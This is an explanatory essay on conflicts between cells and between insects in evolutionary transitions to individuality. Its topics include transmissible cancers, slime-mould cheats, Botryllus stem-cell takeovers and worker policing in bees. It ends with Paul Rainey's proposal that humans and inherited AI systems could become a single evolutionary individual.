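Some inherited disorders in people arise this way. The stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's life, and certain mutations make them multiply faster, so a growing share of his sperm carries these mutations as he ages. A child who inherits one has it in every cell. The same response to growth signals that helped the stem cells spread then disrupts the child's development.

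### Setting the germline apart

Many animals also separate their germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the rest of the body early in development. This happens after four cell divisions in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about six and a half days after fertilisation in mice, and several weeks after it in people. When researchers removed the future germline cells from sea urchin embryos, the animals developed normally but had no eggs or sperm. In animals with a separate germline, mutations in other cells disappear when the body dies, however fast the mutant cells divide.

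In the 1980s, the biologist Leo Buss argued that the early separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body evolved because of conflict between cells. Howe and colleagues think this division of labour probably began because it made groups more productive, and that conflict may later have favoured earlier separation. In the algae related to *Volvox*, for instance, a cell can't swim for long while reproducing. In *Volvox* itself, some cells swim and others reproduce, so the colony can do both at once.

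Many animals don't set aside reproductive cells early in development. Sponges, the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep cells throughout life that can produce both body tissue and eggs or sperm, and some starfish can regrow their reproductive organs. Some animals also go for long periods without a single-cell bottleneck. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting, and these worms seem to function as well as sexual ones.

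That is a problem for the theory, which predicts that selfish cells should build up in such worms. Asexual flatworms do carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than sexual ones, so selection has more differences to act on. Howe and colleagues report that open conflict between cells seems rare even in animals that lack these protections, but biologists have hardly looked for it. It's also possible that an occasional bottleneck is enough to prevent conflict.

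### Cancer and cancers that spread

Cancer is the most obvious conflict between cells. It starts when mutations free a cell from the normal limits on its division. Selection between bodies has favoured several defences, including genes that suppress tumours, an immune system that destroys some abnormal cells, and stem cells that are confined to particular sites. Howe and colleagues compare these defences to policing in honeybee colonies.

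The comparison is limited because a honeybee worker that escapes policing can have sons, but an ordinary cancer can't outlive the body it grows in. Most of the cancer cell's genes have copies in the body's eggs or sperm, but those copies aren't passed on if the body dies before reproducing. The mutations that caused the cancer usually have no copies there, so they disappear when the body dies, however far the cancer has spread.

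This also limits how well cancers can adapt. Selection within a tumour lasts only part of one lifetime, and conditions vary across the tumour. The body's defences have improved over many generations, but they remain imperfect, partly because they use resources that could go to growth, reproduction or fighting infections.

A few cancers outlive the animal in which they began because their cells can move to new hosts. These transmissible cancers spread between dogs during mating and between Tasmanian devils through bites, and they also occur in clams. Each lineage has become an evolutionary individual in its own right, so selection can improve it across many hosts. The dog cancer, for example, has evolved ways to avoid its hosts' defences.

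In effect, these body cells have become parasites that spread horizontally. Once a cell lineage from the dog in which the cancer began could reach other dogs, it acquired a separate evolutionary interest, even though that dog had taken on no new partner.

### When cells gather from different places

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, forms a body by gathering separate cells instead of growing from a single cell. The amoebas live separately in soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. The slug then becomes a fruiting body, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 20% of the cells die to form the stalk, and the rest become spores that can spread to new places.

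Some amoebas cheat by contributing less than their share to the stalk. Suppose a fruiting body needs 200 stalk cells out of 1,000, and half the cells are cheats that never join the stalk. All 200 stalk cells then come from the 500 cooperators, leaving 300 cooperators and 500 cheats as spores, so the cheats rise from 50% of the cells to 62.5% of the spores. But if each group had grown from a single cell, a group of cheats would have no stalk and could spread few spores or none, while a group of cooperators would spread 800.

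Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity*, tested both parts of this argument. For the first part, they started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each of 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations in total, they put a million thoroughly mixed spores on a fresh plate and let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. The amoebas all began as clones, so "low relatedness" here means that the mixing kept separating each new mutant from its own copies, usually leaving it next to amoebas it could exploit.

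By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the researchers mixed the two. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body by themselves, and in one line 69% could not. Spore production fell sharply as the share of these clones in a mixture increased.

The mutants might have spread for another reason, such as being better at catching bacteria. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, checked this by letting amoebas evolve without forming a multicellular body. Clones that couldn't fruit hardly increased, so their advantage in the original experiment probably came from cheating. Walker and colleagues also sequenced the 24 evolved lines and found 15 different mutations in one gene, *grlG*, which suggests selection favoured disrupting it.

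For the second part, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues estimated how often such mutants arise. They grew 90 lines, repeatedly restarting each from one randomly chosen amoeba, and never let any form fruiting bodies, so selection couldn't remove mutants that had lost the ability to fruit. None of the lines lost this ability in almost a thousand generations, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011). With no losses in roughly 90,000 generations across all the lines, the rate is probably below about 1 in 30,000 per generation.

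The researchers calculated that at such a low rate, a colony grown from one amoeba could reach the size of a blue whale before these cheats became a problem. The calculation covers only mutants that can't fruit alone, so it doesn't explain how a real whale avoids cancer.

The word "sufficient" in the paper's title rests on this estimate and calculation, because the researchers didn't run the same competition among amoebas under high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, made the direct comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, using one variant that could fuse with other individuals and one that couldn't. Cheats evolved in all the lines that could fuse, and spore yield fell to about a third on average. Cooperation remained high in the lines that couldn't fuse.

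In wild *Dictyostelium*, the average relatedness within a fruiting body is about 0.98. Researchers have examined more than 2,000 wild clones without finding one that depends on cheating to reproduce. Milder cheats exist in the wild and can persist because they still form normal fruiting bodies on their own. High relatedness therefore protects the amoebas' cooperation from collapse but doesn't remove every conflict. Howe and colleagues note that complex bodies with several types of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division, never in groups that form by gathering, as these amoebas do.

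### When cheats become the next generation

In some bacterial groups, cheats can be useful. When *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a still vial of broth, it uses up the oxygen. Mutants that produce extra cellulose stick together in a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen from the air. Some cells in the mat then mutate and stop making cellulose. These cheats benefit from the mat without helping to hold it together, and if there are too many of them, it sinks.

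Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues used these cheats as seeds in an experiment that they described in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014). Each generation had two phases:

1. One type of mat-forming cell founded a mat, which had to last six days and also produce some cheats.
2. The researchers moved the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to give rise to new mat-forming cells. One of these founded the next mat.

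A lineage died out if its mat collapsed too early or if it failed to produce the next type of cell, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. Because a mat without cheats left no descendants even if it lasted the full six days, the cheats now served as a germline and the mat cells as a body.

After ten generations, a single lineage had replaced all the others. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* that this lineage had evolved a simple genetic switch. A gene that controls cellulose production contains a run of seven identical DNA letters. Adding or losing one letter turns the gene off, and another error of this kind can turn it back on. The winning lineage had a mutation in a DNA repair gene that made these errors much more common, so it could change reliably between mat cells and seeds. No such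 switch evolved when the groups reproduced in a way that removed the cheats.

Doulcier and colleagues continued the experiment for ten more generations, with and without the switch. Lineages without it died out more often. In wider vials, where mats collapsed more easily, all the surviving lineages without the original switch descended from one vial. A new switch that depended on a different repair gene also evolved there.

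Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the success of the groups had become "decoupled" from the success of their cells. Several members of the team later questioned this description in Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues' *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). The important change for judging a merger was in how the groups reproduced. Mat cells could leave descendants only through cheats, and cheats only by producing mat cells again, so each type depended on the other's success.

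This alignment relied heavily on the researchers. They kept the lineages apart, decided when each phase ended and replaced failed lineages with surviving ones. In an ordinary vial, the same cheats would sink the mat.

### Sea squirts that share their blood

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, a small marine animal, starts life as a single cell but can later fuse with a neighbour. Its larva settles on a surface and buds repeatedly to form a colony of genetically identical bodies, called zooids, that share blood vessels. New zooids replace the old ones every week. The colony's germline stem cells travel through the blood to the new zooids, where some develop into eggs and sperm.

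When two colonies grow into contact, the tips of their blood vessels touch. The colonies either reject each other, with inflammation where they meet, or fuse and share blood. After fusion, stem cells from each colony can enter the other's zooids. In 1996, the biologists D. S. Stoner and Irving Weissman described how one colony's cells could take over the reproductive organs of both. The commentary *Open questions* calls this "cuckoo-like" because the winning colony's cells reproduce while contributing very little to building a body.

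Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman (2005), in *Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian*, reproduced the pattern of winners and losers by transplanting cells between colonies. The stem cells kept their competitive ability in the new colony, so the ability belongs to the cells. Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, found that winning stem cells move faster and in larger clusters. This seems to give them a slight advantage in reaching the sites where eggs and sperm develop.

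Most fusions do not end in a complete takeover, which Fentress and De Tomaso saw in 15% of the compatible pairs they tested. When the stem cells are evenly matched, both partners reproduce. But a takeover can leave the loser much worse off, depending on how closely related the partners are. Suppose each colony would produce 100 eggs, and the winner of a takeover produces all 200. The table shows what this is worth to the losing colony, counting each of its own eggs as 1 and each of its partner's eggs as *r*.

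| Partner | Both reproduce | Partner takes over | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (*r* = 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full sibling (*r* = 0.5) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Clone (*r* = 1) | 200 | 200 | 0 |

If each colony had an equal chance of winning, fusing would be a fair bet even with an unrelated colony, since it would get 200 eggs half the time and none the other half. Fair meiosis similarly gives each allele an equal chance of entering a gamete. In *Botryllus*, however, competitive ability is heritable, and the same genotype wins each time researchers repeat a pairing. A colony with a losing genotype would therefore do better to avoid fusing with strong competitors, especially unrelated ones.

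### How the colonies limit fusion to likely kin

Whether two colonies fuse depends on a single recognition gene. Each colony has two copies of the gene, and two colonies can fuse if they share at least one version of it. Rinkevich (2025) reports in *From seabed to sickbed* that a population contains 100 to 300 versions.

If there were 100 equally common versions and every colony had two different ones, two unrelated colonies would match about 4% of the time, or about 1.3% of the time with 300 versions. A parent and its offspring always match, and full siblings match 75% of the time if their parents had four different versions between them. A match is therefore good evidence of kinship, but it is weaker evidence when few neighbours are kin. With 100 versions, if only one neighbour in 20 were a full sibling and the rest were unrelated, about half of all fusions would be between unrelated colonies.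 In practice, larvae with matching versions tend to settle near each other, which makes fusion with kin more likely.

Laird and colleagues suggest that the recognition gene evolved to protect colonies from parasitic stem cells. This fits the arithmetic, but the gene is only a rough test of relatedness. Colonies that share one version can fuse even if the rest of their genes are very different, and close relatives that share no version reject each other.

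The test also happens only where the blood vessels touch, so the recognition gene does not keep out foreign cells that enter another way. When researchers bypassed this point by transplanting zooids between incompatible colonies, the zooids disappeared within days, but some of their cells survived and multiplied in the new colony.

### What a fused colony can hide

Fusion can have advantages. Slime mould slugs made from several clones are larger and travel further than the separate slugs those clones would form, and young corals that fuse gain size quickly when they are most vulnerable. Fungi, red algae and some termite colonies also fuse. But we can't tell from a fused body's size or survival which partner will reproduce.

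After two *Botryllus* colonies fuse, one partner's zooids usually disappear over a week to eight months, leaving what looks like a single colony. Rinkevich notes that one partner often takes over the body while the other takes over the germline. The surviving zooids can then feed and protect the eggs and sperm of the partner that seems to have vanished.

A body grown from one egg also leaves reproduction to a small minority of its cells, but those cells carry the same genes as the rest. In a fused colony, the cells that reproduce may carry only one partner's genes. Both kinds of body have a division of labour and can be free of open conflict, so telling the two kinds apart requires knowing whose genes enter the eggs and sperm.

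Separating the partners does not necessarily undo a takeover. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes crosses in which researchers let colonies with different pigment genes fuse for a few days and then separated them. Some colonies kept producing offspring with their former partner's genes for 15 rounds of budding, and in a few cases all their offspring carried those genes. Fentress and De Tomaso report that a winner's dominance can last for years after surgical separation. The losing colony can feed and grow independently again, but its eggs and sperm still carry its former partner's genes.

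## Insect colonies

In an insect colony, as in an animal's body, a few members reproduce while the rest find food, build and defend. But the members of a colony are usually relatives but not clones, so a worker bee usually loses something genetically if another bee becomes the queen.

### One mate for life

If a termite queen breeds with one king for life, all her young are full siblings, so each gains as much from an extra sibling as from an offspring of its own (*r* is 0.5 for both).

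In ants, bees and wasps, a worker's relatedness to her siblings also averages 0.5 if the queen produces equal numbers of each sex, but it is higher for sisters than for brothers. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set, all from their mother. Full sisters get identical genes from their father, because he has only one set, and share half of the genes from their mother, so their *r* is 0.75. A worker shares genes with her brothers only through their mother, so her *r* with them is 0.25.

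Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, points out that relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule when a queen has only one mate for life. A worker who could raise four young alone does better by staying if she adds even slightly more than four siblings. If her mother had mated with two males, her average relatedness to her siblings would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, and she would need to add more than 5.3. Monogamy must also be lifelong because a daughter who has lost the ability to breed can't change course if her mother takes a new mate. Termite kings stay with their queens, and queens in ants, bees and wasps mate only at the start of adult life.

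In *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008), Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues collected mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants and used the species' family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. They had data for eight of the nine lineages in which eusociality evolved, and in all eight the ancestral queens mated with one male. Queens with many mates appeared later, and only where workers had already lost the ability to mate and found colonies.

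The biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the data left out many lineages that never became eusocial, according to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* similarly argues that if most ancestral species mated once anyway, the eusocial lineages would show the same pattern even if single mating had no effect. The late appearance of mating with multiple males fits Boomsma's theory better than would be expected by chance, but it too has other possible explanations, such as that a larger colony may need more sperm than one male can supply.

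Theoretical models also differ on how much monogamy matters. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, compares two almost identical models that gave opposite results. In one, a helper takes over the nest if her mother dies, and helping usually spreads faster when females have several mates. In the other, the whole group dies with the mother, and monogamy favours helping. Switching the assumption about what happens after the mother's death reverses each model's result.

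*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that eusociality could evolve even when females had two or three mates, if colonies were productive enough. But at the productivity measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, it could evolve only when females had one mate. Monogamy therefore seems to make the evolution of eusociality much easier without being strictly necessary.

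### Whose sons should a worker raise?

Monogamy can make a worker willing to help, but it doesn't remove conflict over who produces the colony's males, because workers in many species can produce sons from unfertilised eggs even though they can't mate.

The chance that a gene in a worker has a copy in a particular male through shared descent is 0.5 for her own son, 0.25 for her brother, 0.375 for a full sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's son. If the queen has *n* unrelated mates who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

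| Queen's mates | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons | Which should a worker favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Other workers' sons |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Queen's sons |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Queen's sons |

If the queen has more than two mates, a worker can spread more of her own genes by destroying other workers' eggs. With ten mates, 100 sons of other workers have a genetic value of 15 to a worker, while 100 of the queen's sons have a value of 25. But 100 sons of her own would be worth 50, so each worker would do best if she alone could lay. The queen benefits from stopping all workers from laying, however many mates she has, because her sons are worth twice as much to her as her grandsons.

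Some biologists use "life-for-life" relatedness, which also weights each male by his expected contribution to future generations. If the queen produces all the males, the figures are the same as in the table. If workers produce them all, every figure for males doubles. The threshold stays at two mates either way.

### How honeybees remove eggs

Honeybee queens mate with about 10 to 20 males, so workers should police each other. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs and 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs survived, so a queen-laid egg was about 67 times as likely to survive.

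Those counts appear in the supplement to *Enforced altruism in insect societies* by Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006). In honeybee colonies with a queen, workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, but only about 0.13% of adult males are workers' sons, according to estimates in the same supplement.

Worker-laid honeybee eggs are generally viable, since colonies without a queen typically raise many males from them. This is evidence against some biologists' suggestion that the bees were only clearing away eggs that would never hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), also write that honeybees don't treat dead queen-laid eggs this way.

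Relatedness explains much, but not all, of the variation between species in the share of males that are workers' sons. In a comparison of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. An earlier analysis of 50 species had found no effect of relatedness. Workers also police each other's reproduction in some species whose queens usually mate once, such as the hornet *Vespa crabro*. They may benefit in other ways, for example if nestmates that are prevented from laying eggs work harder.

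### Coerced altruism

Biologists call it altruism when an animal gives up offspring of its own to help others reproduce. To find out how much altruism relatedness alone could produce, Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider a colony without policing. A worker who lays replaces some of the colony's other males with her own sons, but she stops working, so the colony raises fewer young. If most males are workers' sons, the two effects balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

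(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14% for one mate, 33% for two and 54% for ten. In a real honeybee colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays. Relatedness could therefore persuade about half of honeybee workers to work, but it can't explain why nearly all of them do.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this explanation in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less likely worker-laid eggs were to survive than queen-laid eggs. They counted a worker as egg-laying if she had active ovaries. The table shows five of the ten species.

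| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, queen present | Egg-laying workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp (*Dolichovespula norwegica*) | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

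Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. More workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if relatedness alone restrained them. Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation can't establish cause, but the pattern remained after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for the species' shared ancestry.

In colonies without a queen, policing stops and the effect of relatedness reverses, so fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related. The honeybee figure of 36% comes from colonies that had been without a queen for 31 days, when laying peaked. The workers raise a last batch of males, and then the colony dies out.

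Losing the queen is close to an experiment in lifting policing, because workers regain the option to lay eggs. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) shows that effective policing can entirely remove a worker's incentive to lay, and its abstract calls the workers' response "acquiescence". The incentive evidently returns when policing ends, so the underlying conflict was still there. But losing the queen changes more than policing. The colony also has no new siblings for its workers to raise, which makes working less worthwhile.

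The Norwegian wasp doesn't fit this account well. Its policing is 94% effective, yet losing the queen made almost no difference to the share of workers with active ovaries. The threat of policing may restrain these workers much less than it restrains honeybee workers.

### Surplus queens in *Melipona*

Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens through food. They raise future queens in large cells on royal jelly and give the other larvae too little food to develop into queens. Only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56% would if the larvae could choose.

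In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells, so the adults can't control a larva's caste by underfeeding her. With one mate per queen, the same calculation predicts that 20% of females will become queens, and up to 20% do in real colonies. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The surplus queens can't work or found colonies alone, and the workers soon kill them.

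A honeybee colony wastes far fewer larvae than a *Melipona* colony, even though honeybee larvae have more to gain from becoming queens. They have more to gain because honeybee queens mate more often, which makes the larvae less closely related to each other. Fewer larvae are wasted because the adults decide which ones become queens. By the standard of colony productivity, this is a very good resolution of the conflict, but the adults impose it on the larvae.

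Controlling larvae's food does not always stop them from becoming queens. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens that colonies raise but head only 22% of colonies. Their low chance of heading a colony probably explains why only 0.6% of the larvae in worker cells develop into queens.

### Killing the queen and invading other colonies

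Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, which frees them from her policing. Relatedness (see table) helps to explain why this can benefit them. If the queen mated once, workers gain by replacing her sons with their own and each other's. But they lose any further sisters she would have produced, so killing her should benefit them most when she has few daughters left to produce. Bourke cites a 2015 study by Kevin Loope that linked queen killing in a social wasp to high relatedness among workers. Bourke notes that a body has no equivalent, since its other cells have no genetic reason to destroy the germline early.

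Some workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* avoid policing by laying eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped.

Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can found a lineage of near-copies of herself without mating. One such clone has spread through colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. The host workers fail to remove its eggs, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. The clone's workers reproduce in place of the host queen and do little of the colony's work, and the colony eventually collapses. Like a transmissible cancer, the clone outlives its hosts by spreading to new ones.

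### Was there conflict at the origin?

All these conflicts occur in colonies that already have workers and queens. In his 2022 book, *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part in how such colonies began. According to Bourke's summary, Boomsma says the transition happened when some females began to develop irreversibly into workers that could never mate. He holds that this happened only in families with two founders committed for life and no genes entering from outside. Each worker was as closely related to its siblings as it would have been to its own offspring, so there was no conflict to resolve. Policing and other such conflicts came later and affected how colonies shared resources, but not how they acquired them.

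Bourke agrees that workers had no conflict over whether to help, but thinks they faced two other decisions, one of which was whether to develop as a worker or a queen. Even in a closed, monogamous family, each larva has an interest in becoming a queen. Bourke accepts, though, that the adults could probably keep this potential conflict from becoming an actual one.

The other decision was whether a worker should keep the ability to mate and replace her mother. The table uses a termite-like family, with full siblings and a worker who mates with an unrelated male.

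| Party | Relatedness to new young if the queen stays | Relatedness if a worker replaces her |
|---|---|---|
| The worker who takes over | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each other worker | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A worker who replaces the queen gains nothing from the resulting change in relatedness, and everyone else loses. She does gain if the queen is failing, since there may soon be no more siblings to raise. The first colonies were probably small, so a worker had few rivals for the queen's place and a reasonable chance of outliving her. Bourke therefore expects workers to have resisted losing the ability to mate until they no longer had a realistic chance of replacing the queen. He suggests that larger colonies reduced this chance, and that resolving conflicts helped colonies to grow.

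Bourke doubts that early families were as closed as Boomsma proposes. In such families, workers could not have mated with outsiders and stayed, and the conflict over replacement could not have arisen. But females of many solitary bees and wasps mate with outside males while still using a nest. Workers of bumblebees and some wasps retain the organ that stores sperm, and few ants have lost their ovaries entirely, which suggests that workers became sterile gradually. Bourke also questions the division between acquiring and sharing resources, because each larva that becomes a surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker to gather food.

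Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the origin. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025), Boomsma restricts his claim to colonies with permanent castes. He accepts that mothers may manipulate offspring in societies where helpers can still breed, but says coercion can't establish permanent, unconditional altruism. He also thinks permanent castes did not evolve from such societies. If he is right, models in which a mother coerces helpers, including the one where coercion later turns into agreement, may describe a separate branch of social evolution.

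Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who emphasise coercion in modern colonies, also find little evidence for it when colonies first evolved. But Nonacs points to the bee *Megalopta genalis*, in which mothers seem to produce helpers by controlling their food. He adds that in several species where daughters can breed, researchers found that helpers gained less by staying than they could have expected to gain by leaving.

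I think Bourke's arithmetic refutes the claim that there was no potential conflict, because the conflict over caste arises even under Boomsma's assumptions. It doesn't show that conflict affected what happened. If adults controlled every larva from the beginning, there may have been no struggle, but only because the larvae couldn't resist.

### Termite colonies that fuse

Several termite families may live in the same piece of wood and meet as they expand. Some meetings end in slaughter and others in fusion. In experiments with *Reticulitermes speratus*, colonies killed intruders from groups with a higher proportion of nymphs (young that can develop into breeders) than their own, but accepted intruders from groups with a lower proportion, possibly because these newcomers add workers to feed the host's nymphs.

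In 2009, Philip Johns, Barbara Thorne and colleagues published an experiment with the dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis*, whose helpers can still become breeders. They staged meetings between unrelated colonies. Kings and queens died in the fighting, and the survivors of both colonies then lived and worked together. Helpers from one or both colonies became new breeders, and breeders from different colonies sometimes mated.

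Suppose one new king and one new queen produce all the young. Their origins make a large difference to the other helpers:

| New breeders | Colony A helpers' relatedness to the young | Colony B helpers' relatedness to the young |
|---|---|---|
| One from each colony | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two siblings from colony A | 0.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, helpers from colony B raise young that are no more related to them than strangers. The helpers may still benefit from staying, because they can become breeders if a king or queen dies. Thorne suggests in *Homebound Termites Answer 150-Year-Old Evolution Question* (2009) that the killing of founders may have encouraged the first termite helpers to stay at home, where they had a better chance of inheriting a colony than of founding one safely.

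Howard, Johns and colleagues (2013), in *Frequent colony fusions provide opportunities for helpers to become reproductives*, argue that fusion regularly gives helpers in this species a chance to breed. If early termites lived similarly, their families were not closed to outsiders, and the chance to breed may have mattered as much as kinship in keeping helpers at home. Boomsma's theory could still hold for the later step to permanent castes, since *Zootermopsis* helpers have not taken that step. When a breeder dies in one of these colonies, several helpers may begin to develop into replacements. In some related termites, more helpers do so than the colony needs, and nestmates kill the surplus breeders.

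## The proposal that a human and an AI could become one evolutionary individual

When two termite colonies fuse, both can already reproduce, and what matters is whose young the survivors raise. A person who uses an AI system may have children, but the AI has no offspring in the same sense. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey proposed in 2023 that this could change under a simple rule requiring children to receive copies of their parents' AI. Natural selection would then act on each person and AI together, and the two might eventually become one evolutionary individual.

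### Rainey's argument

Natural selection can act on humans because they vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Personal AI systems vary too, because they adapt to their users, but they don't reproduce. Rainey argues that people could easily supply the missing step:

1. A law requires everyone to have a personal AI. It learns from its user and affects the user's health, spending and choice of partner, and therefore how many children the user has.
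2. When a child is born, the parents copy the contents of their AI onto a new device for the child.
3. Human–AI pairs now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. If a particular combination leads to larger families, it becomes more common.
4. Over many generations, selection makes the partners more dependent on each other, until they stay together without the law.

An AI could pass from parent to child without being built into human eggs or sperm. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information still on them. The AI would depend on people from the start, and people would come to depend on it later.

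Rainey accepts that people could also hand down hammers, and that a good hammer might help its owner raise a family, but he replies that a hammer can't learn from its owner or respond to what the owner does. He therefore expects people and AI to become dependent on each other much faster than people and hammers would.

### Ecological scaffolding and the red-and-green experiment

The law in this argument is an example of what Rainey calls ecological scaffolding. A group that can't yet reproduce as a unit may still evolve like one if its surroundings make it behave as though it could.

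He illustrates this with a pond where reeds stand well apart. A bacterium that sticks to a reed can grow into a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The reed holds the mat in place, and the gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. A mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat may then start a new one on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the mat its founder came from, so mats have parents and offspring, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a group. Cells that make long-lasting mats do better over time, even if they divide more slowly. The mats may later evolve their own way of reproducing and no longer need the reeds.

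For partners of different kinds, Rainey relies on an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains were genetically identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. The researchers put an even mixture into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and discarded the rest. They then moved two samples of about 100 cells from each surviving community into separate fresh wells, restoring the total to 60. In a control, they chose the 30 survivors at random.

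Green cells grew faster than red ones. After 35 cycles, every control community was entirely green, but the communities selected for colour were still yellow. Random sampling could also upset the even mixture, since a sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community can easily contain 40 red cells or 60. Selection between communities was strong enough to overcome both effects.

The experiment shows that selection on pairs of partners can stop one partner from displacing the other. It doesn't show that their interests came to coincide. Green cells still gained by outgrowing red ones within each well, as the control without selection against this shows.

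It also does not show the step most important to Rainey's argument, in which the partners evolve their own way of staying together. He predicts that longer selection would favour, for example, red cells that attach themselves to green ones, because their communities would produce more yellow offspring. His support for this is theoretical. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) modelled communities whose members could evolve to affect each other's growth. According to Rainey, the modelled communities evolved ways of correcting an uneven start, and offspring continued to resemble their parents after the scaffold was gone. *Individuality Through Ecology* likewise stresses that a group's new traits need to be stable outside the environment that produced them.

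The experiment is also a poor guide to how quickly people would change. Half the communities left no descendants in each cycle, whereas a law about copying AI would not stop anyone from having children. The 35 cycles took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years.

The law might have to last for much of that time. Rainey considers a different scheme in which a government divides people into closed breeding groups and splits the successful ones. He thinks such groups would never hold together without outside enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking burdensome rules. Similarly, until people depended specifically on their parents' AI, anyone who could get a better one would have a reason to evade the law.

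### From inherited devices to three routes

Rainey's 2023 article appeared before the rapid rise of large language models (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, 2026). In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion article in *PNAS* about a very different kind of AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes the *PNAS* article's opening paragraphs, which describe an AI that is spread across the world, works as a single system and does not replicate, but learns from people and influences them.

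The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early signs of such a merger. AI already affects people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. The two biologists imagine a future in which humans could provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

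Families would not pass down a global AI of this kind, so it doesn't fit the 2023 argument. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* deals with this by separating three routes. "Autogenic" means the new partner comes from within a lineage, as AI and transmissible cancers do.

| | Persistent AI | Replicating AI | Inherited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI continues | Developers retrain and update it | It forms its own evolving lineages | Children receive a copy of their parents' AI |
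| Do human–AI pairs reproduce as units? | No | They could, if AI lineages became reliably tied to people | Yes |
| Closest current example | Large language models | Digital organisms in research | Phones and accounts that parents hand down |

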